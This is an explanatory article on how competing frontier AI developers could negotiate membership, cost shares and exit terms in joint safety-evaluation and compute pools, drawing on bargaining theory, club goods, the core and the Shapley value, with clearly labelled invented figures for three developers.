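# How Competing AI Developers Negotiate Membership and Cost Shares in Joint Evaluation and Compute Pools

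## What would rival AI developers share, and what is there to negotiate?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before release, mostly using internal teams. In a shared evaluation arrangement, several developers jointly pay for and use tests of their models, either through a common body or under a contract. In a compute pool, several parties contribute computing capacity, and each has a right to use the pooled capacity. Both arrangements can save money. Joint testing may also make the results more credible, since a developer that tests its own model has an interest in a favorable result.

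In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators, partly because they thought the field was allocating its effort badly and putting up barriers to sharing knowledge. Developers already exchange methods through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The savings from any such scheme would depend on what a testing programme contains.

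### What an evaluation consists of

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon. It starts with threat modelling, in which specialists set out how an attack might unfold and which steps most would-be attackers currently fail at. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that build on threat modelling.

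The least demanding assessment is a comparison, in which testers run a new model through benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and check whether it scores above an older model that the developer has already judged acceptable. This takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts believe is an obstacle for attackers, such as laboratory technique. It often includes red-teaming, where experts act as attackers, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most extensive assessment is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the whole sequence of steps in an attack. Some use the model and others use ordinary online resources, and the evaluators compare their success rates. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model.

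All three depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers try different prompts and give the model software tools. They often use a special version with fewer safety restrictions, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. Someone then has to read the output, which can run to hundreds of pages, to check whether the model failed a task or the task itself was faulty.

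### Which costs developers can share

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes "model neutral" tests, which can be designed without access to the model being tested, from tests that rely on elicitation methods testers have to work out again for each model. A model-neutral test costs about the same to design whether one developer uses it or five do.

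Test design is therefore the easiest thing to share. It includes the threat models, questions, scoring rules and protocols for trials with human participants. Some of the ingredients are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Members could use the same flaw to test all their models, as long as nobody leaks it. Threat simulations also suit joint funding. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge risk across the field and applying the findings to comparable models.

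In 2026 the US think tank IFP estimated that a fully equipped Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, would cost up to $84 million a year. Staff would cost $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. Each technical employee would cost about $350,000. Computing would add only 8% to the cost of staff and overheads, or just under $6 million. A developer's costs would differ because it pays higher salaries, tests mainly its own models and does not write national standards. But if building tests costs a developer roughly twice as much as running them, partners could share a large part of its evaluation spending.

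IFP also assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major updates, which looks optimistic. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking" because leading models now score so highly on existing tests. If tests become obsolete quickly, developers can share their design just as easily, but they have to keep paying for updates instead of paying once, so they depend on one another's money for longer.

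Developers can share expert staff and secure facilities, within limits. A developer may need virologists or offensive security specialists for three weeks, then hardly need them for the next three months. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out, using outside experts saves developers from keeping large standing teams for every type of risk. Shared experts can serve members in turn, though two members that finish models in the same month will want the same people. A common facility for dangerous tests spreads the cost of locks, clearances and isolated networks. Each developer must still satisfy itself, at its own expense, that the facility leaks nothing about its model to rivals.

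Developers mostly cannot share computing time, because evaluators have to run every test afresh on every model. The nine-model leaderboard for *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of mathematics rather than safety, took 3,069 runs and cost $125,606, for example, and more than half of that money went on problems that one model or none could solve. Credible results also need repetition. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 putting nine models through nine benchmarks once, and estimates that eight repetitions would cost roughly $320,000. Testers cannot safely save money by cutting runs short, because the limit on an agent's computing budget affects how capable it appears, as the UK AI Security Institute shows in *More compute, more capability*. *The Price of Progress* (2025)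 finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply.

Partners can avoid paying for the same run several times. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist each buying overlapping tests of overlapping models, with little reuse of the detailed results. A single run that all four trusted would replace several.

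The remaining costs stay with each developer whatever agreement it signs. Its engineers must prepare the less restricted version of the model, help testers elicit its abilities and supply documentation. Its lawyers and security staff must decide what outsiders may see. The Frontier Model Forum warns that replicating a developer's tests exactly may be infeasible where the techniques would reveal company secrets. Each developer also keeps the decision to release its model and the responsibility for it.

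### Benefits that members can withhold, and benefits they cannot

Developers have more reason to share a bill if paying gets them something that non-payers don't get. A club good is something that a group can withhold from non-payers and that several members can use together until they begin to get in each other's way. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965), the standard treatment by the economist James Buchanan, considers a swimming pool that costs more than it is worth to any one household. If neighbours split the cost, each pays less as more of them join, but each also shares the pool with more people. The club reaches its best size when the saving from one more member equals the nuisance that the newcomer causes.

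The same arithmetic applies to a testing facility. Suppose one costs $12 million a year, split equally among its members. When there are *s* members, adding another saves each existing member 12/*s* − 12/(*s* + 1) million dollars. A third member saves each existing member $2 million, a fourth saves each $1 million, and a fifth saves each $0.6 million. If every newcomer also delays the existing members' tests, costing each of them $0.8 million, the club should stop at four members.

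Buchanan's example assumes that members are identical and join to use the pool. AI developers differ in size and compete with each other, so a newcomer may also harm existing members in ways unrelated to queues. For example, a safety certificate does less to help a developer win customers once its closest rival has one too.

A pool can easily withhold certificates, machine time, places in the testing schedule and access to private test questions from developers that don't pay, but those developers still benefit if joint testing increases public trust in the industry or prevents a disaster. They can also use any methods the pool publishes, just as companies that have never paid the Frontier Model Forum a fee can read its technical reports. Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from an arrangement without paying for it. Free-riding becomes more tempting as more of the arrangement's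 value takes the form of trust and published knowledge.

Members have some say over how much they share with outsiders. They can keep their methods private and charge for access, but outsiders then have less reason to believe the results. If they publish everything, developers may train their models on the test questions, which would make the scores unreliable. They could instead publish the methods and keep the questions private.

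Who pays for evaluations also affects their credibility. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and the former evaluator Lawrence Chan told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." Thurnherr and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in evaluators that rely on repeat business from the companies they assess. Collective funding would reduce any single developer's influence over the evaluator, but it would do less to reduce the influence of the industry as a whole. The public may not trust a certificate from a body that the certified companies control.

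A compute pool is closer to Buchanan's swimming pool than a shared evaluation arrangement is. When one developer uses an hour on a processor, the others lose that hour, whereas a test design can be reused any number of times. Members of a compute pool therefore have to settle who gets priority when everyone is busy, but they can easily exclude a non-payer by refusing it an account. In a shared evaluation arrangement, the harder problems are free-riding and secrecy, because much of the benefit reaches developers that do not pay and the evaluators handle models that rivals would like to know about. Sharing compute also raises different competitive stakes, since extra processors can directly help a rival train a better model. A developer that quits a compute pool may be able to take its hardware away, while one that quits an evaluation body cannot recover the money it spent on existing tests,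 though it keeps what it has learned about them.

### Admission, cost shares and terms of leaving

Negotiators have to decide who may join, because the bill depends on who is in the group. A new member shares the fixed costs, but it also takes up evaluators' time and may learn how its competitors test their models. Existing members might insist on minimum security standards, or on a promise to submit every major model for testing. An applicant that fails to meet such a condition will wonder whether the members set it for safety or to keep a competitor out.

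Developers also have to divide the costs, which requires a fee base, the quantity used to calculate contributions, such as revenue, use or computing expenditure. Any fee base benefits some members more than others. A charge per test suits a developer that releases one model a year, while a charge on revenue falls heavily on the company with the largest sales, even if it tests little. Charging for use works well for costs that arise with each model, such as computing time, but it does not settle who should pay for test design, which costs the same however many models are tested.

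Finally, they need terms for leaving. The contract might require notice of one month or two years. A departing member might owe its share of the cost of a facility that the others would not have built without its participation. The parties also have to agree whether it can keep using tests it helped fund. Easy exit makes joining less risky for a hesitant developer, but the evaluation body then has more trouble hiring specialists on long contracts because its income for the next year is uncertain.

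These terms affect one another. A developer might accept a high fee if it can leave at short notice, or a long commitment if the members agree to delay a particular rival's admission.

### An example with three developers

The figures below are invented to illustrate the bargaining models and do not estimate any real company's spending. Three developers, A, B and C, each need a year of testing. The table gives the annual cost, in millions of dollars, for every group that could do the work together.

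| Group | Cost if the group works jointly | Cost if its members work separately | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A and B | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| A and C | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| B and C | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 96 | 130 | 34 |

Full cooperation costs 96 instead of 130 and so saves 34, whereas the best pair saves 20.

Figures like these could arise from the split between shareable and unshareable costs. Suppose all three developers need one block of test design worth 10, A and B both need a second block worth 10, and A and C both need a third worth 5. Each also needs work specific to its own models, worth 35 for A, 20 for B and 15 for C. If they work together, they pay for each block once instead of paying for the first three times and the others twice, which saves 20 + 10 + 5 = 35. Running a three-member body costs 1, so the net saving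 is 34. Pooling doesn't reduce the 70 of model-specific work, however many developers join.

The table includes only costs. It leaves out the value of a certificate, public trust or an advantage over a competitor, and it assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs.

A coalition is any group of developers that could make an agreement among themselves. By convention, a single developer also counts as a coalition. The table lists all the coalitions. A developer's stand-alone cost is what it would pay to do the same work without partners, which is 60 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C.

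The disagreement point is what each party gets while no agreement is in force. If the three developers negotiate for eight months and keep testing separately in the meantime, they bear costs at yearly rates of 60, 40 and 30 during those months. An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good and doing something else. For instance, B might leave and sign a long contract with a commercial evaluator for 38 a year.

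A side payment is money that one party gives another on top of the agreed division of costs. Suppose the three developers split the total cost of 96 equally, at 32 each. C would then pay 2 more than it pays alone, so it would refuse on cost grounds. A, whose bill would fall from 60 to 32, could give C a side payment of 5. Compared with working alone, A would then save 23, B would save 8, and C would save 3. C may still object that 3 is too small a share of the total saving of 34.

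## How do two developers split a cost, and what do their alternatives change?

Testing together would cost developers A and B from the example above $80 million a year, $20 million less than testing separately, which would cost A $60 million and B $40 million. Both save money if A pays between $40 million and $60 million of the joint cost and B pays the rest. Within that range, the less one developer pays, the more the other must pay. Bargaining theory can now predict an exact split. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that economists long believed theory could identify only the range, and that the final split depended on "bargaining ability". The predicted split depends on what A and B can do while they negotiate and on what they would do if they gave up.

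### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for the deal that two parties should expect to reach, without describing how they haggle. Nash assumed that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences. He measured each party's gain over the disagreement point in utility, a numerical scale of how much a party wants an outcome, and required the deal to meet four conditions:

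- **Efficiency.** The parties do not settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off.
- **Symmetry.** If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Ruling out deals that they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.
- **Scale invariance.** The units used for each party's utility make no difference.

Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the deal that maximizes

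(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities under the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that total more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a larger product. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which gains also never total more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry imply that (1, 1) is the solution for the larger set. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, the independence condition implies that it is the solution there too.

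Suppose that A and B would each test alone if they had no agreement, and that a dollar is always worth the same to them. If A pays $*x* million, A gains 60 − *x* and B gains *x* − 40, in millions of dollars. At *x* = 45, the gains are 15 and 5, with a product of 75. At *x* = 50, both gain 10, which gives the maximum product, 100. So A pays $50 million and B pays $30 million. In general, A pays half of the joint cost plus half of the amount by which its stand-alone cost exceeds B's, so both developers save the same amount.

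The split changes if one developer values each extra dollar saved less than the last. Suppose B is short of cash and badly wants to secure some saving, so its utility rises with the square root of what it saves. The product of the two developers' utilities is then largest when B saves $6.7 million and A saves $13.3 million. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that the party more afraid of losing the deal will give up more to secure it.

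The independence condition is the easiest to dispute. Suppose A's board forbids it to pay more than $50 million. Nash's solution does not change, because A was already going to pay $50 million. But B can no longer hope to push A up to $60 million, so B's negotiators might reasonably feel that their position is weaker. A rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky takes account of the best result each side could hope for, and under it the cap would lower A's bill.

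### Alternating offers, and why patience pays

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models bargaining as a series of offers. One party proposes a split, and the other either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes a counter-offer. This can continue forever, but delay makes any deal less valuable. Each party has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a dollar received one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a party's share loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay.

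Rubinstein ruled out threats that a party would not want to carry out when the time came. The proposer then offers the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and waiting. Call the first party's share *x* when it proposes, and the second party's share *y* when it proposes. With discount factors δ₁ and δ₂,

1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.

Solving the two equations gives the first proposer a share of

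*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

This is the only outcome consistent with credible threats, and the parties agree in the first round. If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% of the gain. If both are 0.99, it gets 50.3%, so going first hardly matters when the parties can answer each other quickly.

Patience still matters when offers follow each other quickly. If B's losses from delay grow twice as fast as A's, A gets two-thirds of the gain. A developer with plenty of cash can wait longer than one that has to launch a product before its money runs out. Muthoo makes the same point about trade talks, where poor countries tend to be more eager to settle than rich ones and get worse terms.

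The form of the delay cost also matters. Rubinstein considered parties that lose a fixed sum each round, such as a monthly legal bill, instead of a percentage of their share. If the first proposer's bill is even slightly lower than the other party's, the first proposer takes the whole gain. If its bill is higher, it gets only the other party's cost for one round. Small differences in legal costs seldom decide everything in real negotiations, so it would be unwise to take precise percentages from a model like this. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein add that if parties can split a sum only in whole percentage points, and each loses less than 1% by waiting a round, any division can be an equilibrium. They think people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than that. With three parties, the model also no longer predicts a single division, so larger groups need other methods.

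### Where each alternative enters the bargain

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the right disagreement point in Nash's formula depends on why the parties want to settle. The paper studies two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the parties want to settle because an agreement is worth less to them the later it comes. In the other, some outside event might end the talks. Both versions lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the disagreement point differs between them. Applied economists often used whatever a party could get elsewhere as the disagreement point, which can therefore be a mistake.

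If delay is the problem, the disagreement point is what each party receives while the talks continue, which Muthoo calls an inside option. A homeowner selling her house can live in it during the negotiations, and the more she enjoys living there, the higher the price she can hold out for. She gets an outside option, such as another buyer's fixed offer, only by ending the talks.

If A and B both keep testing on their own while they negotiate, working alone is the disagreement point, and they agree that A will pay $50 million and B will pay $30 million.

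Now suppose neither can release a model until the tests are done, and neither can start testing alone without abandoning the talks. Each values a year of tests at $100 million, and both get nothing while they talk. An agreement gives them tests worth a combined $200 million for $80 million, a gain of $120 million. If they are equally patient, each takes $60 million of that gain, so each pays $40 million.

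Working alone would also cost B $40 million, so threatening to leave gets B nothing. A's threat is even weaker because working alone would cost it $60 million. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option changes the deal only if it is better than what its owner would get by staying. In that case, the other side has to match it but need not offer more.

The table shows what happens when B's stand-alone cost changes and A's stays at $60 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

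| B's stand-alone cost | Both test alone during talks: A pays | B pays | Both releases wait during talks: A pays | B pays |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 55 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 40 | 40 |

When both developers keep testing, each $1 drop in B's stand-alone cost lowers its bill by 50 cents. When releases are on hold, a drop in that cost from $45 million to $40 million doesn't change B's bill. A further drop to $30 million lowers the bill by $10 million, because A has to match B's alternative.

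An outside option can also protect the weaker side. Suppose releases are waiting and B loses from delay twice as fast as A. If the split depended only on patience, A would get $80 million of the $120 million gain, and B would pay $60 million of the $80 million cost. But B can test alone for $40 million, so it will not pay more than that, and A has to pay the other $40 million.

Many real talks fall between these cases, because something may end them before either side chooses to leave. For example, a government might start offering its own tests. For such talks, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein calculate the disagreement point by multiplying each party's payoff after a breakdown by λ / (λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ is the party's discount rate. Suppose releases are waiting, both rates are 10% a year, and a breakdown would leave A and B testing alone. Testing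 alone is worth 100 − 60 = $40 million to A and 100 − 40 = $60 million to B. Half of each amount counts, so the disagreement point is $20 million for A and $30 million for B. They share the remaining $70 million equally, so A pays $45 million and B pays $35 million. The higher the breakdown rate is relative to the discount rate, the closer they get to the 50–30 split.

These results assume that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to keep that party in the talks. The economist Avner Shaked studied talks in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as a trader might by hanging up the phone. That party can then present its offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes the ultimatum and others in which it doesn't, so the model no longer gives a single answer.

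A developer may also try to make a weak threat believable by committing itself in public. Suppose B's chief executive tells investors that the company will never pay more than $35 million. If breaking that promise would be embarrassing enough, A may agree to pay $45 million, which is still much less than it would pay to work alone. Muthoo warns that this can backfire when both sides do it. If A also promises to pay no more than $35 million, $10 million of the bill is left unpaid, and the talks may fail even though both would gain from a deal.

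### What experiments found

The two ways of treating an outside option give different predictions. Suppose two equally patient people are dividing $10, and one of them could leave with $2. If the $2 is the disagreement point, that person gets $6, because the two split the other $8 equally. Under the outside option principle, each person gets $5. If the option is worth $6 instead, its owner gets $8 under the first approach and $6 under the second.

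Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested these rival predictions in bargaining between people. The outside option principle performed well compared with the conventional use of the option as the disagreement point. This is evidence against automatically crediting a developer for every alternative it could name.

A later experiment largely refuted the theory's predictions. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied four things in combination: how fast delay reduced the prize, whether a player had an outside option, how likely the talks were to end by chance, and who moved first. Players often wasted some of the available gain. Those without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behavior tended to differ more between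 two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference.

Fairness is probably part of the explanation. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the two players different discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Its data fitted a model in which people gradually adjust to earlier rounds and tend to reject unequal offers.

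For A and B, the direction of these effects is more believable than the exact amounts. A much better alternative should help B, but A may refuse to pay $50 million while B pays $30 million, even if A should accept under the model. Companies may care less about fairness than individuals do, since boards and finance departments review their decisions. But executives have to explain to their colleagues why a competitor is paying less for the same tests.

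### In-house testing or a waiting release?

The 50–30 split is the better starting point for developers with internal testing teams, because they can keep using those teams during talks. This split favors B, whose costs are lower, so B has good reason to point out that it can manage in the meantime. A would prefer to negotiate when both companies are waiting for results, because it would then pay $40 million.

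Customers may trust a joint certificate more than a developer's own report, in which case the certificate is part of what the developers gain by agreeing. Suppose both keep testing in-house during the talks, and the certificate is worth $8 million a year more to B than to A. B then pays $34 million instead of $30 million, and A pays $46 million. The less trusted developer may pay more than it otherwise would because it needs the certificate more.

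The waiting case applies to a developer that cannot release its model without the joint tests, perhaps because a large customer insists on them or because it never built its own testing team. Such a developer loses sales each month the talks continue.

The two developers may also be in different positions. Suppose A's release is waiting, while B tests in-house during the talks and gets tests worth $100 million for $40 million. The disagreement point is now zero for A and $60 million for B. With equal patience, they would split the remaining $60 million of the gain equally, so A would pay $70 million and B only $10 million. But A can test alone for $60 million and would leave rather than pay more, so B has to pay the other $20 million. A then pays as much as it would have paid alone, and B keeps the entire $20 million saving. This result is extreme, and the experiments suggest that A might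 well refuse, but it shows how much a developer can lose by negotiating while its finished model awaits release.

A developer's bargaining position may change during the talks. For example, a developer might have enough tests for its current model but none for the next one, which is due in six months. Positions also change during strikes, as strikers' funds run out and employers gradually hire replacements. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* finds that the long-run threat largely determines the settlement, and that disputes last longer when their costs rise over time. If the same holds here, six months of spare tests may help a developer less than its negotiators hope, because the other side knows the developer has none for its next model.

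Rival developers can also hurt each other while they negotiate, for example by cutting prices or hiring away each other's evaluators. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties play a separate game in every round that ends without a deal. If the parties are patient enough, many outcomes are possible, including wasteful delay, even when both are rational and know everything about each other. The 50–30 split therefore assumes that A and B carry on as normal during the talks and do not use the market to pressure each other.

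### Improving an alternative before talks

A party can prepare for negotiations by making it easier to wait or leave. Muthoo gives the examples of a union that builds up a strike fund and a company that stockpiles finished goods. Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's supply of coal before its confrontation with the miners' union. A developer could hire more testers, stock up on test questions or get a quote from a commercial evaluator.

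Some of this spending only changes how the developers split the joint cost. Suppose A and B will both keep testing during the talks, and each could spend $4 million beforehand to cut its stand-alone cost by $10 million. The joint cost is $80 million whether or not they do. The table gives each developer's total bill, including any preparation spending, in millions of dollars.

| Who prepares | A's total | B's total | Combined |
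|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Only B | 55 | 29 | 84 |
| Only A | 49 | 35 | 84 |
| Both | 54 | 34 | 88 |

Each developer saves $1 million by preparing, whatever the other does. If both prepare, their bargaining advantages cancel out and each ends up $4 million worse off than if neither had. They have also removed the reason to cooperate, since their stand-alone costs are now $50 million and $30 million, which together equal the cost of working together. Muthoo describes the same danger in marriage, where partners who both keep making divorce more attractive for themselves may end up preferring it.

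The incentives differ when releases are waiting. A gains nothing by cutting its stand-alone cost from $60 million to $50 million, because testing alone would still cost more than the $40 million it pays in the joint deal. B saves the full $10 million if it cuts its stand-alone cost from $40 million to $30 million. A could instead fund something it can use during the talks, such as a small team that keeps some products moving. That would make waiting easier, but it would not lower A's bill here, because B already pays $40 million and would leave to test alone if A asked for more. If testing alone would instead cost B at least $50 million, and the team were worth $20 million a year to A after its costs, A's bill would fall from $40 million to $30 million.

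Building up an alternative before talks can also annoy the other side. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option that improved its bargaining position but added nothing to the value of the trade. Standard theory predicts that the seller gains by investing. The experimenters expected buyers to be less generous if they saw the investment as opportunistic, and the results broadly supported this. A developer that sets up a rival testing programme a month before talks may get a similar reaction.

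An outside option can even hurt its owner when neither party knows how much the other values the deal. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller that can end the talks and sell elsewhere. Buyers who put a low value on the goods normally show it by holding out for a better price. They are less able to do so if the seller might leave, which makes it harder for the seller to tell them from buyers who value the goods highly. Those high-value buyers no longer always accept at once, and the seller ends up with less.

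Some preparation is useful whether or not the developers reach a deal. An in-house team can check the joint body's work, or take over if the talks fail. The clearest waste is duplicate test design that a developer buys to strengthen its bargaining position and stops using once it signs. The exit terms govern what happens to a developer's alternatives after it joins.

Choosing when to open talks may be the easiest way for a developer to prepare. A developer can wait for months if it opens talks just after a release, but not if it opens them just before one. A and B may disagree about which month is best.

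## Which cost shares give no group of members a reason to leave?

Once C joins the talks, any two of the developers can sign a deal and leave out the third. Economists tend to study groups like this with cooperative game theory, which sets aside how the parties bargain and models what each possible group could achieve by itself. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats the core and the Shapley value as two of the theory's most central ideas.

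In the running example, A, B and C would pay $60 million, $40 million and $30 million alone, and $96 million together. The pairs would pay $80 million (A and B), $75 million (A and C) and $60 million (B and C).

### The core

The core is the set of cost divisions under which no group of members could do better on its own. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, define it by two conditions. The members' shares must add up to the joint cost, and no coalition may pay more in total than it would cost that coalition to do the work without the others:

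Σ *x*ᵢ (over all members) = *c*(*N*), and Σ *x*ᵢ (over the members of *S*) ≤ *c*(*S*) for every coalition *S*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the share that member *i* pays, *c*(*S*) is the cost of the work if coalition *S* does it alone, and *N* is the full group.

Each limit on what a pair pays also sets a minimum for the third developer. If B and C together pay no more than $60 million of the $96 million, A must pay at least $36 million, which is the amount A's membership adds to the cost of testing for B and C. By the same reasoning, B must pay at least $21 million and C at least $16 million. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, points out that the limits, which give members a reason to stay, are equivalent to the minimums, which prevent one group from subsidizing another.

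An equal split is the easiest rule to explain, but C would refuse to pay its $32 million, as the earlier example showed. B and C would also pay $64 million between them, although they could do the work as a pair for $60 million.

Shares based on revenue fail in the other direction, by charging the largest company too much. Suppose A earns 70% of the three companies' combined revenue, B earns 20% and C earns 10%. A would then pay $67.2 million, more than its stand-alone cost of $60 million. C would pay $9.6 million, although its membership adds $16 million to the bill.

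If the developers pay in proportion to their stand-alone costs, each gets a discount of about 26%. A pays $44.3 million, B pays $29.5 million and C pays $22.2 million. No developer or pair could pay less by leaving, so this division is in the core. As long as cooperation saves money, the rule never charges a member more than its stand-alone cost, but it can charge a pair more than the two would pay together outside the pool. If B and C could work together for $50 million, they would leave instead of paying a combined $51.7 million.

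Partners do not always choose a division in the core. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, studied 18 municipalities in southern Sweden that could share a water system costing 83.8 million kronor. Dividing the cost by population would charge the group around Malmö 34.2 million kronor, although it could supply itself for 20.8 million. The municipalities nevertheless chose population shares for their actual joint project. Young and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data for a more equitable method, and add that rising costs had since called the arrangement into question.

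Experiments at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, also suggest that bargainers can miss the core. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources* reports that players in the institute's earlier cost-sharing games settled outside the core, but that all three later groups reached it after the organizers added a normative prompt. Three games are a very small sample, but negotiators may need someone to work out what each subgroup could do alone before they notice that a proposal is unstable.

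### Averaging over every order of joining

The core usually contains many divisions, so the developers still have to pick one. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a single division. If members joined one at a time and each paid what it added to the bill, early members would tend to pay more, because later ones could use what the group already had. The Shapley value removes this effect by averaging each member's payment over all possible joining orders. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

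| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 16 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 21 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 36 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 45 | 21 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 36 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 46.2 | 28.7 | 21.2 |

In general, with *n* members, member *i* pays

*x*ᵢ = Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*c*(*S*) − *c*(*S* without *i*)],

where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that includes *i*, and *s* is the number of members in *S*. For A, this is a third of 60, plus a sixth of 40 and a sixth of 45, plus a third of 36.

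The result is in the core, so no group of members would pay less on its own. A and B come closest to gaining by leaving, but they pay $74.8 million together and would pay $80 million as a pair.

Negotiators could also reach these averages, which are the Shapley value, with a simple rule that requires no knowledge of game theory. In the example, each developer pays for its own model-specific work, the users of each block of test design split its cost equally, and all three developers split the $1 million cost of running the joint body equally. A's bill of $46.2 million then consists of $35 million for its own work, $3.33 million for the block that all three need, $5 million for the one it shares with B, $2.5 million for the one it shares with C, and $0.33 million for the joint body.

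The economists Baker and Thompson proposed a similar rule for airport runways. A large aircraft needs a longer and stronger runway than a small one, but a runway built for large aircraft also serves small ones. Under their rule, every landing contributes equally to the cost of a runway for the smallest aircraft. Every landing by a larger type then contributes equally to the cost of extending it for the next size, and so on. Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that this rule gives the Shapley value.

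Littlechild and Thompson (1977) applied the model to Birmingham Airport in 1968–69. In their figures, as reproduced by Young, a runway for the smallest type of aircraft, the Fokker Friendship, had an annual capital cost of £65,899, or £4.86 for each of the 13,572 landings. A runway for the largest type, the Boeing 707, cost £117,676 a year, but 707s landed only 22 times. They alone covered the final £2,236 of that cost, about £102 a landing, which brought the charge for each 707 landing to £162.24. Even so, the 22 landings together paid only about 3% of the runway's cost. A developer that needs an unusual and expensive test might likewise pay the full cost of that test but only a small part of the cost of the common ones.

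### What the Shapley value requires

Shapley proved that only one cost-sharing rule satisfies four conditions. One is that the shares must add up to the bill, or the joint body would run a surplus or a deficit. Another, called symmetry, is that two developers that affect every group's costs in the same way must pay the same. Anyone who thinks a richer company should pay more for identical tests rejects symmetry, because the cost table does not include revenue.

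Under the dummy condition, a developer whose membership never saves anyone money must pay its stand-alone cost. Suppose developer D joins the pool, but its models are so unusual that it can share nothing with A, B or C. If the members split all savings equally, D gets a quarter of the $34 million saving, so A, B and C would do better without it. Negotiators might drop the condition to help a small newcomer, but the other members would pay for that help.

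The remaining condition, additivity, means that each developer pays the same total whether the group divides the whole bill at once or divides each part separately and adds up the shares. Proportional shares break this condition. A pays $44.3 million if the developers pool the whole bill, but $45.8 million in total if each pays directly for its own model-specific work and they pool only the shared costs. The work and its overall cost are the same either way, but A has a reason to argue over which costs go into the pool.

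Young derived the Shapley value from a different requirement. If a developer makes its models easier to test, so that it adds no more to any group's cost than before and less to some, its bill should not rise, whatever the others do. Among rules that cover the total bill and treat identical members alike, only the Shapley value always meets this requirement. That is a strong reason to use it in a pool that recalculates its fees every year and wants members to keep costs down.

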